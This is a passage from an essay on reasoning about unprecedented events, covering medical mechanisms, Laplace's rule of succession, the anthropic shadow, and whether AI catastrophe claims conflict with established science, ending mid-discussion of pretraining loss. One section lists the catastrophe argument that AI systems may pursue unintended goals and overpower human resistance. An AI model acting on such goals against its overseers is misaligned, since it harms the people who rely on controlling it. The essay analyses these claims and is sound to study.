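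Williamson's example is whether mobile phones cause cancer. The largest study found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, as did a large Swedish study. The International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak. According to Williamson, the agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation for the correlation, though it did not rule out that phones cause cancer.

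Howick thinks good trials can be enough to establish that a treatment works when its mechanism is unknown, and cites aspirin and anaesthesia. Williamson can answer that doctors knew these drugs worked through some mechanism, even if they didn't know which. Howick objects that if doctors knew this only because the drugs worked, the requirement for a mechanism is circular and adds nothing to the evidence from trials. Wilde (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* that a strong version of the thesis faces a plausible counterexample, but that defenders who weaken it must give up their preferred account of how causal claims explain things in medicine.

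Howick's criticism is convincing against a strict requirement for evidence of a mechanism. The design of a large randomised trial makes most rival explanations improbable, so evidence about mechanisms adds less. That evidence matters more when the correlation is weak and comes from observing people who chose their own behaviour, as with mobile phones.

Evidence about mechanisms can also mislead. Researchers had reason to think that oestrogen lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, so hormone replacement therapy should have protected women's hearts. Observational studies seemed to confirm this. Then a randomised trial published in 2002 suggested that the therapy increased deaths from heart disease and stroke, at least among women over 60. Howick notes that in the earlier studies, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones could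 hardly explain that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill thought biological plausibility was helpful but said "we cannot demand" it, because it depends on "the biological knowledge of the day". Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), who quote Hill in *Turtles all the way down*, add that a demand for mechanisms has no natural end. Lower blood pressure prevents strokes because vessels are less likely to tear, but one can then ask why vessels tear, and so on down to the laws of physics. They also warn that researchers can usually find a mechanism to fit whatever result they get.

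Hill's point applies well to Semmelweis but badly to homeopathy, because the chemistry that counts against homeopathy is much more secure than the biology of any given period. The physician Kimball Atwood, writing for the website Science-Based Medicine, argues that advocates of evidence-based medicine overlook this difference when they rank doubtful clinical trials above firmly established basic science. Atwood wants doctors to interpret trials with Bayes' theorem, and suggests trying different priors on a homeopathy trial that is significant at P = 0.04. Such a result has a likelihood ratio of at most about 8. If the prior odds that the remedy works are 1 to 8, the posterior odds are about even. If the prior odds are 1 to 99,999, which Atwood considers far too generous, the posterior odds are still only about 1 to 12,000.

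Howick prefers to judge an implausible trial by its methods. One such trial, published in 2001, involved 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, researchers had someone pray for a random selection of them, and found that these patients had had shorter fevers (P = 0.04) and shorter hospital stays (P = 0.01), years before the prayer. Howick objects that the prayer made no significant difference to deaths, that the other differences were tiny, and that the researchers may have chosen the outcomes afterwards. These are good criticisms, but even a flawless trial with the same result shouldn't have convinced anyone, because P = 0.01 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 28, far too little for a claim that causes can work backwards in time.

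### The cost of a detailed story

A missing mechanism can make people too sceptical, and a vivid one can make them too credulous. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. For any two statements,

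$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Adding a step to a story makes it easier to picture, but cannot make the whole story more likely to be true.

Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. Suppose a doctor was 95% sure that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, 70% sure that the beats caused deaths rather than merely accompanying a damaged heart, and, if so, 70% sure that the drugs did no other harm large enough to cancel the benefit. The chance that all three were true was about 47%, so the doctor should have thought it slightly more likely than not that the reasoning was wrong somewhere. Trials later found that drugs of this kind were useless or harmful, and by one estimate that Howick cites, they killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam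 War.

Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms when the causal chain is short and well tested. For example, radiotherapy shrinks large goitres (swellings of the thyroid gland), and a goitre that presses on the windpipe makes breathing harder. Earlier studies had shown that the treatment was generally safe. Researchers nevertheless ran a trial, which found that it helped patients breathe.

Learning of a mechanism can still be a good reason to raise one's credence in the effect. A geologist who gave drift 22% after reading Jeffreys might then read Holmes and realise that convection was more promising than anything included in "something else". The geologist might now give 25% to drift through convection and 10% to drift through other causes, raising the total for drift to 35%. Drift through convection is still less probable than drift overall.

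Besides proposing convection, Holmes thought the circulating rock was probably glassy, without crystals. In fact, the mantle is mostly crystalline rock that flows very slowly while remaining solid. It would have been a mistake to believe every detail of his account, or to reject continental drift because the rock beneath the crust isn't glass.

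## Lack of precedent

Doctors could count the patients aspirin helped before they knew how it worked. An event that has never happened has no past cases to count, but the number of times it could have happened and didn't is still evidence of how likely it is. For example, there is more reason to expect a bridge to survive the next winter if it has stood for eighty winters than if it has stood for two.

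### The rule of succession

Richard Price, Hume's opponent on miracles, edited the essay in which Thomas Bayes worked out how to reason from observed frequencies to unknown chances. In an appendix, Price imagined someone throwing a solid, like a die, without knowing how many sides it has or how it is weighted. He thought that if it showed the same face a million times in a row, that face would be extremely probable on the next throw, but not certain.

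Laplace's rule of succession gives a number for the remaining doubt. After n trials in which an event has never happened, its probability on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

For Price's solid, the chance of a different face is about one in a million.

The derivation assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p on every trial, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the result with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball along a table and marks where it stops. The mark's distance from the left end, as a fraction of the table's length, represents p. Each later ball is a trial, and the event happens if that ball stops to the left of the mark. Suppose the first n of these later balls all stop to the right. Including the ball that set the mark, there are now n + 1 balls on the table, so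 the next one can take any of n + 2 places in the left-to-right order. The balls are all alike, so each place is equally likely, and only one is to the left of the mark.

Calculus gives the same answer:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

If the event has happened s times in n trials, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's example made the rule of succession notorious. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. But Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that critics usually leave out Laplace's next sentence, in which he says that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes days and seasons. Price had also warned that such calculations assume "a previous total ignorance of nature".

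The rule also requires the trials to be alike, in that the order of the results doesn't matter. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which they aren't. A ten-year-old has survived ten years out of ten, so the rule gives the child an 11/12 chance of living another year, but it gives an 80-year-old a higher chance, 81/82.

The uniform prior is a strong assumption too. It gives every event a 50% chance of happening on the first trial. The online essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Another essay, *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, notes that a uniform prior treats a chance below 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Yet many processes succeed only in rare circumstances, and there is seldom a reason to expect a chance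 of about 0.3456.

### Room for "never"

If an event hasn't happened in the first n of N trials, then with a uniform prior, the probability that it won't happen in any of the N is (n + 1)/(N + 1). This shrinks towards zero as N grows. Zabell calculates from Laplace's figures that there is only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

Price accepted this consequence and held that no amount of uniform experience makes it even probable that something will always happen. Earman traces this result to Price's uniform prior, which spreads credence over infinitely many values of p and gives none to the single value p = 0. "Never" therefore starts with a probability of 0, and no evidence can raise it. Hume's simple rule, as Earman reads it, made exceptions to a law impossible, whereas Price's prior makes them certain to occur eventually if the trials go on forever.

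The remedy is to reserve some credence for "never" at the start. Wagenmakers (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discusses one adjusted rule, due to the biologist Haldane, whose predictions fit common sense better than Laplace's. The reserve makes a large difference after 80 trials without the event:

| Credence reserved for "never" | Chance on the next trial | Chance that it ever happens |
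|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.015% | 1.2% |

In the second row, the 80 results had probability 1 under "never" and 1/81 under the uniform prior. This likelihood ratio of 81 raises the probability of "never" from 10% to 90%. How much prior probability to reserve for "never" depends on K. Someone who knows about the conservation of energy should reserve nearly all of it when the event is a working perpetual motion machine, but has no reason to do so when the event is a flood.

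### Eighty years without a flood

Suppose a village has kept records for 80 years, and in that time the river has never reached the church door. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/82, about 1.2%, that it will do so next year. Counting in days instead of years makes almost no difference, since 29,220 days without such a flood also give a 1.2% chance of one in the next 365 days.

The unit does matter when the record contains only a few units. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, describe two seismologists with a record of one decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten years and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that avoids the choice of unit. After a time T without the event, the chance that it happens within a further time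 t is

$$\frac{t}{T+t}$$

This gives the seismologists 50% and the village 1.2%. It has the same weakness as Laplace's rule when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The choice of starting point can matter far more. Ten years ago, a town upstream of the village paved over a marsh that used to soak up heavy rain. If the marsh kept the church dry, only the ten years since then are a guide to next year, and the chance of a flood is 1/12, or about 8%. A geologist digging in the churchyard finds no sign of a flood in the last 10,000 years. If the marsh made no difference, all of those years count, and the chance is about 0.01%. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ by a factor of about 800. To choose between them, the villagers need to know how much water the marsh held.

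*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) cites research showing that people who live on flood plains often take the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. It also cites research showing that after engineers build dams and levees, floods become rarer and people take fewer precautions, so each flood does so much more damage that average yearly damage rises. Several years without a flood behind a new levee are good evidence about the effects of ordinary rain, but they reveal little about a storm large enough to overtop the levee.

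The villagers could also look at other valleys. If 40 similar valleys have had 16 such floods between them in 80 years, the general rule gives a probability of 17/3,202, or about 0.5% a year. A flood at this church would still be unprecedented, even though similar churches have flooded.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the event may have a different frequency in each. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave an example. Suppose moving to Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. What should an Englishman with tuberculosis expect? Records of other Englishmen with tuberculosis would help, but there may be only three. Without enough records, the patient needs to know why Madeira harms most Englishmen and whether that cause would affect him.

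In Hume's example, the Indian prince needed to know which circumstances matter before he could decide which past cases counted. Forecasters of AI catastrophe face the same difficulty when they choose which past events to compare it with. A narrow class of events can leave almost no cases, and a broad one can include cases that differ in the respect that matters. Calculating with several classes and seeing how much the answers vary is often better than defending one class.

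### Something new and this new thing

Some unprecedented event happens nearly every day, but any particular unprecedented event is usually very unlikely. The Good-Turing estimate makes it possible to put numbers on the first half of that sentence. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. It says that the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen kind is roughly

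$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 moths of 20 species in a trap, and six of the species have turned up only once. Six of the 100 moths then belong to a species not found among the other 99. If the next moth is like the others, the chance that it will belong to a new species is about 6%.

Now suppose that 300 more species live in the county and have never come to the trap. Their chances add up to about 6%, so the average for each is 0.02%. The naturalist should be quite ready for a new moth and very surprised by, say, a death's-head hawkmoth, unless there is some special reason to expect one. (Potato fields nearby would be a reason, since its caterpillars eat the leaves.)

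The rule of succession gives the missing species too much probability here. Applied to each one separately, it gives 1/102 every time, and the 300 chances add up to 294%. The philosopher W. E. Johnson extended the rule to any number of alternatives, which stops the total from exceeding 100%. With 320 species, each missing one gets 1/420, but together they still get 71%, although just six of the last 100 moths were the only ones of their species. This figure is too high because the extended rule treats all the species as equally likely at the start, when a few common ones make up most of the catch.

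The Good-Turing estimate can also help set the credence of a catch-all hypothesis, such as "something else" in a doctor's diagnosis. Like Laplace's rule, it requires the trials to be similar, so a trap run only in July provides little evidence about moths in November.

Yudkowsky's paper describes a firm that did not allow enough for unprecedented events. Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates, used a model based on past markets. In 1998, after a currency crisis in Asia and a default in Russia, markets behaved as they never had before, and the fund began losing $100 million a day. Its founders called the conditions a "ten-sigma event". They could not reasonably have been expected to predict that exact combination of events, but the fund had borrowed about $125 billion against less than $5 billion of its own, so almost any large surprise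 could have ruined it, and the chance of some large surprise was not tiny.

### Flight and the chain reaction

On 17 December 1903, Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial nuclear chain reaction that kept itself going. Whether either event had a precedent depends on how one describes it:

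| Description | Known precedents beforehand |
|---|---|
| A person makes a controlled, powered flight in a machine heavier than air | None |
| A machine heavier than air flies under its own power | Samuel Langley's steam-driven models, which flew more than half a mile in 1896 |
| A person controls a winged machine in the air | Many glides, including hundreds by the Wright brothers |
| A nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going | None |
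| A chain reaction of any kind keeps itself going | Chemical explosions |
| A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons | Laboratory experiments since 1939 |

In October 1903, after Langley's piloted machine had fallen into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The editorial compared the engineers' task with the slow evolution of birds' wings. The Wrights flew about ten weeks later. An estimate based on the number of failed attempts would have been less absurd, but it would still have treated each attempt as a repeat of the last. The Wrights had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, learned to steer their gliders, and built a light engine, so they were mainly adding power to a glider that already flew.

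Fermi's case shows even more clearly why past failures may be weak evidence. A chain reaction keeps itself going only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. In the autumn of 1942 the Chicago physicists built 16 smaller test piles of uranium and graphite, and none sustained a reaction. The rule of succession would give the next pile a 1/18 chance of success, or about 6%. But the test piles failed because they were so small that too many neutrons escaped. The physicists used them to measure how the materials behaved, then calculated how large a pile would have to be to sustain a reaction. When they tested the full-size pile, they pulled out the last control rod a little at a time, and Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off after each step. After the final step the count kept rising, which showed that the reaction was sustaining itself.

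The fourth row of the table has "none" only because it lists known precedents. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago.

Unprecedented projects that are famous because they succeeded can't show how often such projects succeed. Fusion power had strong precedents in the 1950s, including the Sun and the hydrogen bomb, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. At the end of the century there was still no fusion power station. A broadly similar precedent can show that something is possible, but estimating when it will happen also requires knowing how much of the remaining work is like what people have already done.

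### The anthropic shadow

Human extinction is a special case because nobody can ever find it in humanity's past, whether it is extremely unlikely or humanity has been extremely lucky. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the record of past disasters therefore understates how often potentially extinction-causing ones occur.

Ćirković and colleagues imagine a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 2,000 planets like this, 1,000 have an eruption, and only 100 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. Together with the 1,000 planets that have no eruption, that makes 1,100 planets with someone to study the past. Only 100 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their records, while the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the eruption, the larger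 this factor, and for events that nobody could survive, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They apply the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, to the extent that estimates rely on traces left on Earth. It doesn't apply to evidence from elsewhere. For example, astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes, and the number they see doesn't depend on whether one hit the Earth a million years ago.

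Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument leaves out what survival itself shows. The factor of 5.5 compares a known chance with the records that survivors would typically have, but real survivors know their record and want to find the chance. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 safer ones, each with a 10% chance. An eruption again kills everyone nine times out of ten:

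| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption without survivors | 450 | 90 |

Geologists on one of the inhabited planets find no trace of an eruption. Among planets with survivors, this is nearly as common on dangerous ones (500 of 550) as on safer ones (900 of 910), so the lack of a trace seems to be weak evidence by itself. But safer planets were also more likely to have survivors, by 910 to 550. Together, these facts give odds of 900 to 500 that the geologists' planet is one of the safer ones. They would get the same odds by ignoring survival and comparing the 90% chance of no eruption on a safer planet with the 50% chance on a dangerous one.

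Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened there. She can clearly treat the absence of fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history. Jill could have observed a fatal eruption and Jack could not, but Thomas argues that only the evidence they actually have matters, and that this is the same except that each knows which of the two they are.

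The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence of which gun the player had picked, the player should accept a penny to switch guns for the second round. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because one of the rounds must involve the dangerous gun.

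This is a strong argument against saying that survivors learn nothing from surviving. A defender of the anthropic shadow can still say that survivors should reason as if they had been picked at random from a group of observers. If the group includes only people at the same stage of history, on many planets, then everyone in it is a survivor and survival is no evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that the shadow would then exist, but finds the choice of group arbitrary. It is unclear whether being at the same stage means living on equally old planets or having had language for equally long. This is the same reference class problem that arose for floods, applied to observers.

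In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the choice of class doesn't affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough, though they leave a formal theory for later work. If they are right, an effect that appears only with one narrow class deserves suspicion. Thomas thinks the criticism also applies to *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, in which Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the supposed bias. They considered cosmic disasters that would destroy whole regions of space. If such disasters were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they inferred with 95% confidence that the disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas gets a stronger limit, 4.5 billion years, from the fact alone that none has happened here since the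 Big Bang.

Humanity's own record is therefore probably usable as evidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate that if the annual chance of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 87,000, the species would have had only about a 10% chance of surviving that long. At 1 in 14,000, its chance would have been about one in a million. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, makes these limits on the annual chance of extinction ten times stricter.

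Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether survivorship could have distorted these limits. In one model, a species gains the ability to study its past by chance. Even if this would normally take billions of years, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because on a very dangerous planet only species that gained the ability unusually early would have it, and they would find a short history behind them. The distortion is severe only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks there would be no distortion even then, since surviving that long would still be evidence of low risk.

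The limits apply only to dangers that people have faced all along. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and surviving 80 years is much weaker evidence than surviving 200,000. If the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war had been 5%, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving this long. If it had been 0.5%, the chance would have been 67%, so humanity's survival is little reason to rule out that figure.

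## Which AI catastrophe claims conflict with established science

Most arguments for AI catastrophe combine four claims:

1. Machines can exceed humans across cognitive work.
2. AI can speed up its own improvement.
3. Such systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
4. They could overpower human resistance.

If a law of nature ruled out a claim that the argument for AI catastrophe depends on, nobody could consistently give catastrophe more credence than they give to that law being false. Both sides have appealed to impossibility in this way. Some sceptics think energy, logic or computational complexity will stop machines from matching people, while on the other side the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine.

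Most disagreement about AI catastrophe concerns things other than conflict with established science. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes.

The claim about unintended goals does not conflict with any known law, because nothing in physics or computer science guarantees that a trained system will have the goals its makers chose. Its probability depends on evidence about how AI systems behave.

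### Energy, heat and speed

The human brain does all human cognitive work on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics must allow a physical system to do that work. Any physical barrier to machines that outperform humans would have to allow brains to do this work but prevent machines from doing it better.

Energy does limit computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases heat of at least

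$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. A rough estimate of the brain's activity is 10^15 signals between nerve cells per second, about seven million times fewer. Computer chips are also very far from the limit, so engineers have a lot of room for improvement.

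Machines don't have to run on the brain's 20 watts either. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The cost of electricity and cooling limits how many AI systems people can run and may delay progress, but it doesn't limit how capable a system can be.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case "more intelligent than humans" may have no clear meaning. The paper mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply: imagine a being that has the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster. The claim about cognitive work avoids the problem anyway, because it compares machines with people one task at a time.

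Known physics may not cover everything that brains do. Kent, a physicist who doubts that quantum theory is complete, gives a credence of 0.2 to undiscovered laws connected with consciousness. Suppose a reader accepts that figure, gives such laws a 50% chance of helping people to reason and, if they do, a 20% chance of being impossible for machines to use. The reader's credence that people have an aid to reasoning that machines can never use in this way should then be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. Kent thinks such laws might well help machines, and gives a credence of 0.12 to their making much more powerful computers possible in theory.

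### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that there are true statements of arithmetic that a formal system cannot prove if it is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has proofs a computer can check. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F could prove G, it would prove something false about its own proofs, which a consistent system of this kind can't do. So F can't prove G, which means G is true.

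The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds different from machines. He reasoned that a machine's mathematical output corresponds to some system F, but a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G, which F can't prove, is true. The mathematician Roger Penrose later developed the argument and concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate.

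The weak point is the assumption that F is consistent. F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, so the human does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent, and people often can't tell. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. A system that reproduced everything a mathematician would ever assert would be far more complicated than Frege's, and the mathematician might assert contradictory things. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors and that their considered judgements are sound, which may be true, but Gödel didn't prove it.

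Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that no machine can fully reproduce the human mind, machines could still outperform people at most cognitive work. A chess program beats every human player without proving that its moves are the best.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues wrote that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and called existing systems "at best decoys". A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large instances.

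Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their theorem. An engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that does noticeably better than guessing:

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

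B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains those appropriate in situation s, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as the problem size n grows, but not too quickly.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. They must decide which is true. If the engineer had a fast method of learning from any distribution, they could solve this problem by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beats a coin. But Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be hard, so no such method can exist.

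Guerzhoy points out a problem with the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce D as human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Some of those distributions are unlearnable, such as one in which a cryptographic function scrambles each situation to produce the behaviour. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people who play chess nearly always make legal moves.

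Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, though computers have done this since 2012. The proof would even apply to learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, and accepts that someone might repair the proof. The repair would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an argument that the structure of human behaviour doesn't make it easier to learn.

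Even if the theorem were repaired, much of the catastrophe argument would be unaffected, because a machine could outperform people at science or hacking without imitating them.

### What AI proved in 2026

During 2026 AI systems solved several problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Anthropic's mathematicians worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof came with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026). Claude also settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, in five pages that the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

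OpenAI's systems worked mainly on the theory of computation. They proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). They also proved that the time needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as about n^2.25, though many researchers had expected n^2 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). In optimisation, they solved two major problems (Sophie Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026).

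These results are very strong evidence that machines can do original mathematics, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can check automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

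METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar weakness. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Machines had not exceeded humans across cognitive work by the end of 2026. A sceptic can reasonably cite the machines' remaining weaknesses when forecasting how long that will take, but nobody has identified a law of nature that would make those weaknesses permanent.

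### A proved limit and a trusted conjecture

One of the 2026 results is directly relevant to arguments from intractability. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum.

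Computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis for about 25 years. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation.

The main evidence for the hypothesis was that people had searched for a faster method and failed. Suppose that, before considering this failure, a theorist had given a 20% chance to such a method existing. If the theorist thought people would have had a 90% chance of finding the method if it existed, the failed search should have lowered the theorist's credence to about 2%. If the theorist thought they would have had only a 30% chance, the credence should have fallen to about 15%. Theorists could estimate how good human mathematicians were at such searches only from what those mathematicians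 had found.

Nobody can overturn a proved limit in this way. For example, any method that sorts 1,000 items only by comparing pairs of them needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, and no intelligence can do better. (Someone who can read the numbers on the items may be able to sort them without comparing pairs, since the theorem doesn't cover that.)

It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The refutation doesn't settle this, because a running time like 2^(n/log n) grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c, but faster than any fixed power of n. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. In November 2026 Aaronson wrote in a blog post that a proof of this was not far off, while Fortnow did not expect to see one in his lifetime.

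Arguments that appeal to intractability differ in what they assume:

| Argument | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | None beyond Turing's theorem of 1936 | Proved |
| AI can't solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time | The Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| AI can't solve every NP problem quickly | P and NP are different | Open |
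| AI can't learn human behaviour from examples | Some NP problems have no fast method, even a randomised one, and human behaviour is among the data that are hard to learn | The first part is open, and nobody has shown the second |
| AI can't break a given encryption system | The particular problem behind it is hard in typical cases | Open for most systems in use |

Even where the assumption holds, it limits people too, so a machine doesn't have to solve 3-SAT quickly to exceed them.

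### Self-improvement and harder ideas

The claim that AI can speed up its own improvement faces a more serious objection from the history of research. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improvement is unlikely to produce accelerating progress that takes AI far beyond human intelligence. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers now as in the early 1970s.

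Bottlenecks are another reason. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI does all the other work instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let A be the quality of AI software, R the research effort going into it, and g the rate at which A grows:

$$g = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The constant c sets the scale. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, and if β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as software improves. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows down. But if AI does the research, the effort grows with A. If R is proportional to A^k, then

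$$g \propto A^{k\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress speeds up if kλ is greater than β and slows down if kλ is smaller. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so that ideas get harder to find at the same rate whether k is 1 or 3. If k is 1, each doubling of A reduces the rate of progress by 29%, and if k is 3, each doubling raises it by 41%.

Thorstad's evidence therefore shows that β is above 0, which a worried researcher can accept, but not how β compares with kλ. Chip designers also sustained exponential progress for decades despite diminishing returns, because companies kept hiring more researchers.

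### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published new evidence about the pace of AI progress in the form of a record of the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should use the loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

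*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the data for METR. The loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

This was a surprise because researchers had usually found that loss follows a power law:

$$L = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

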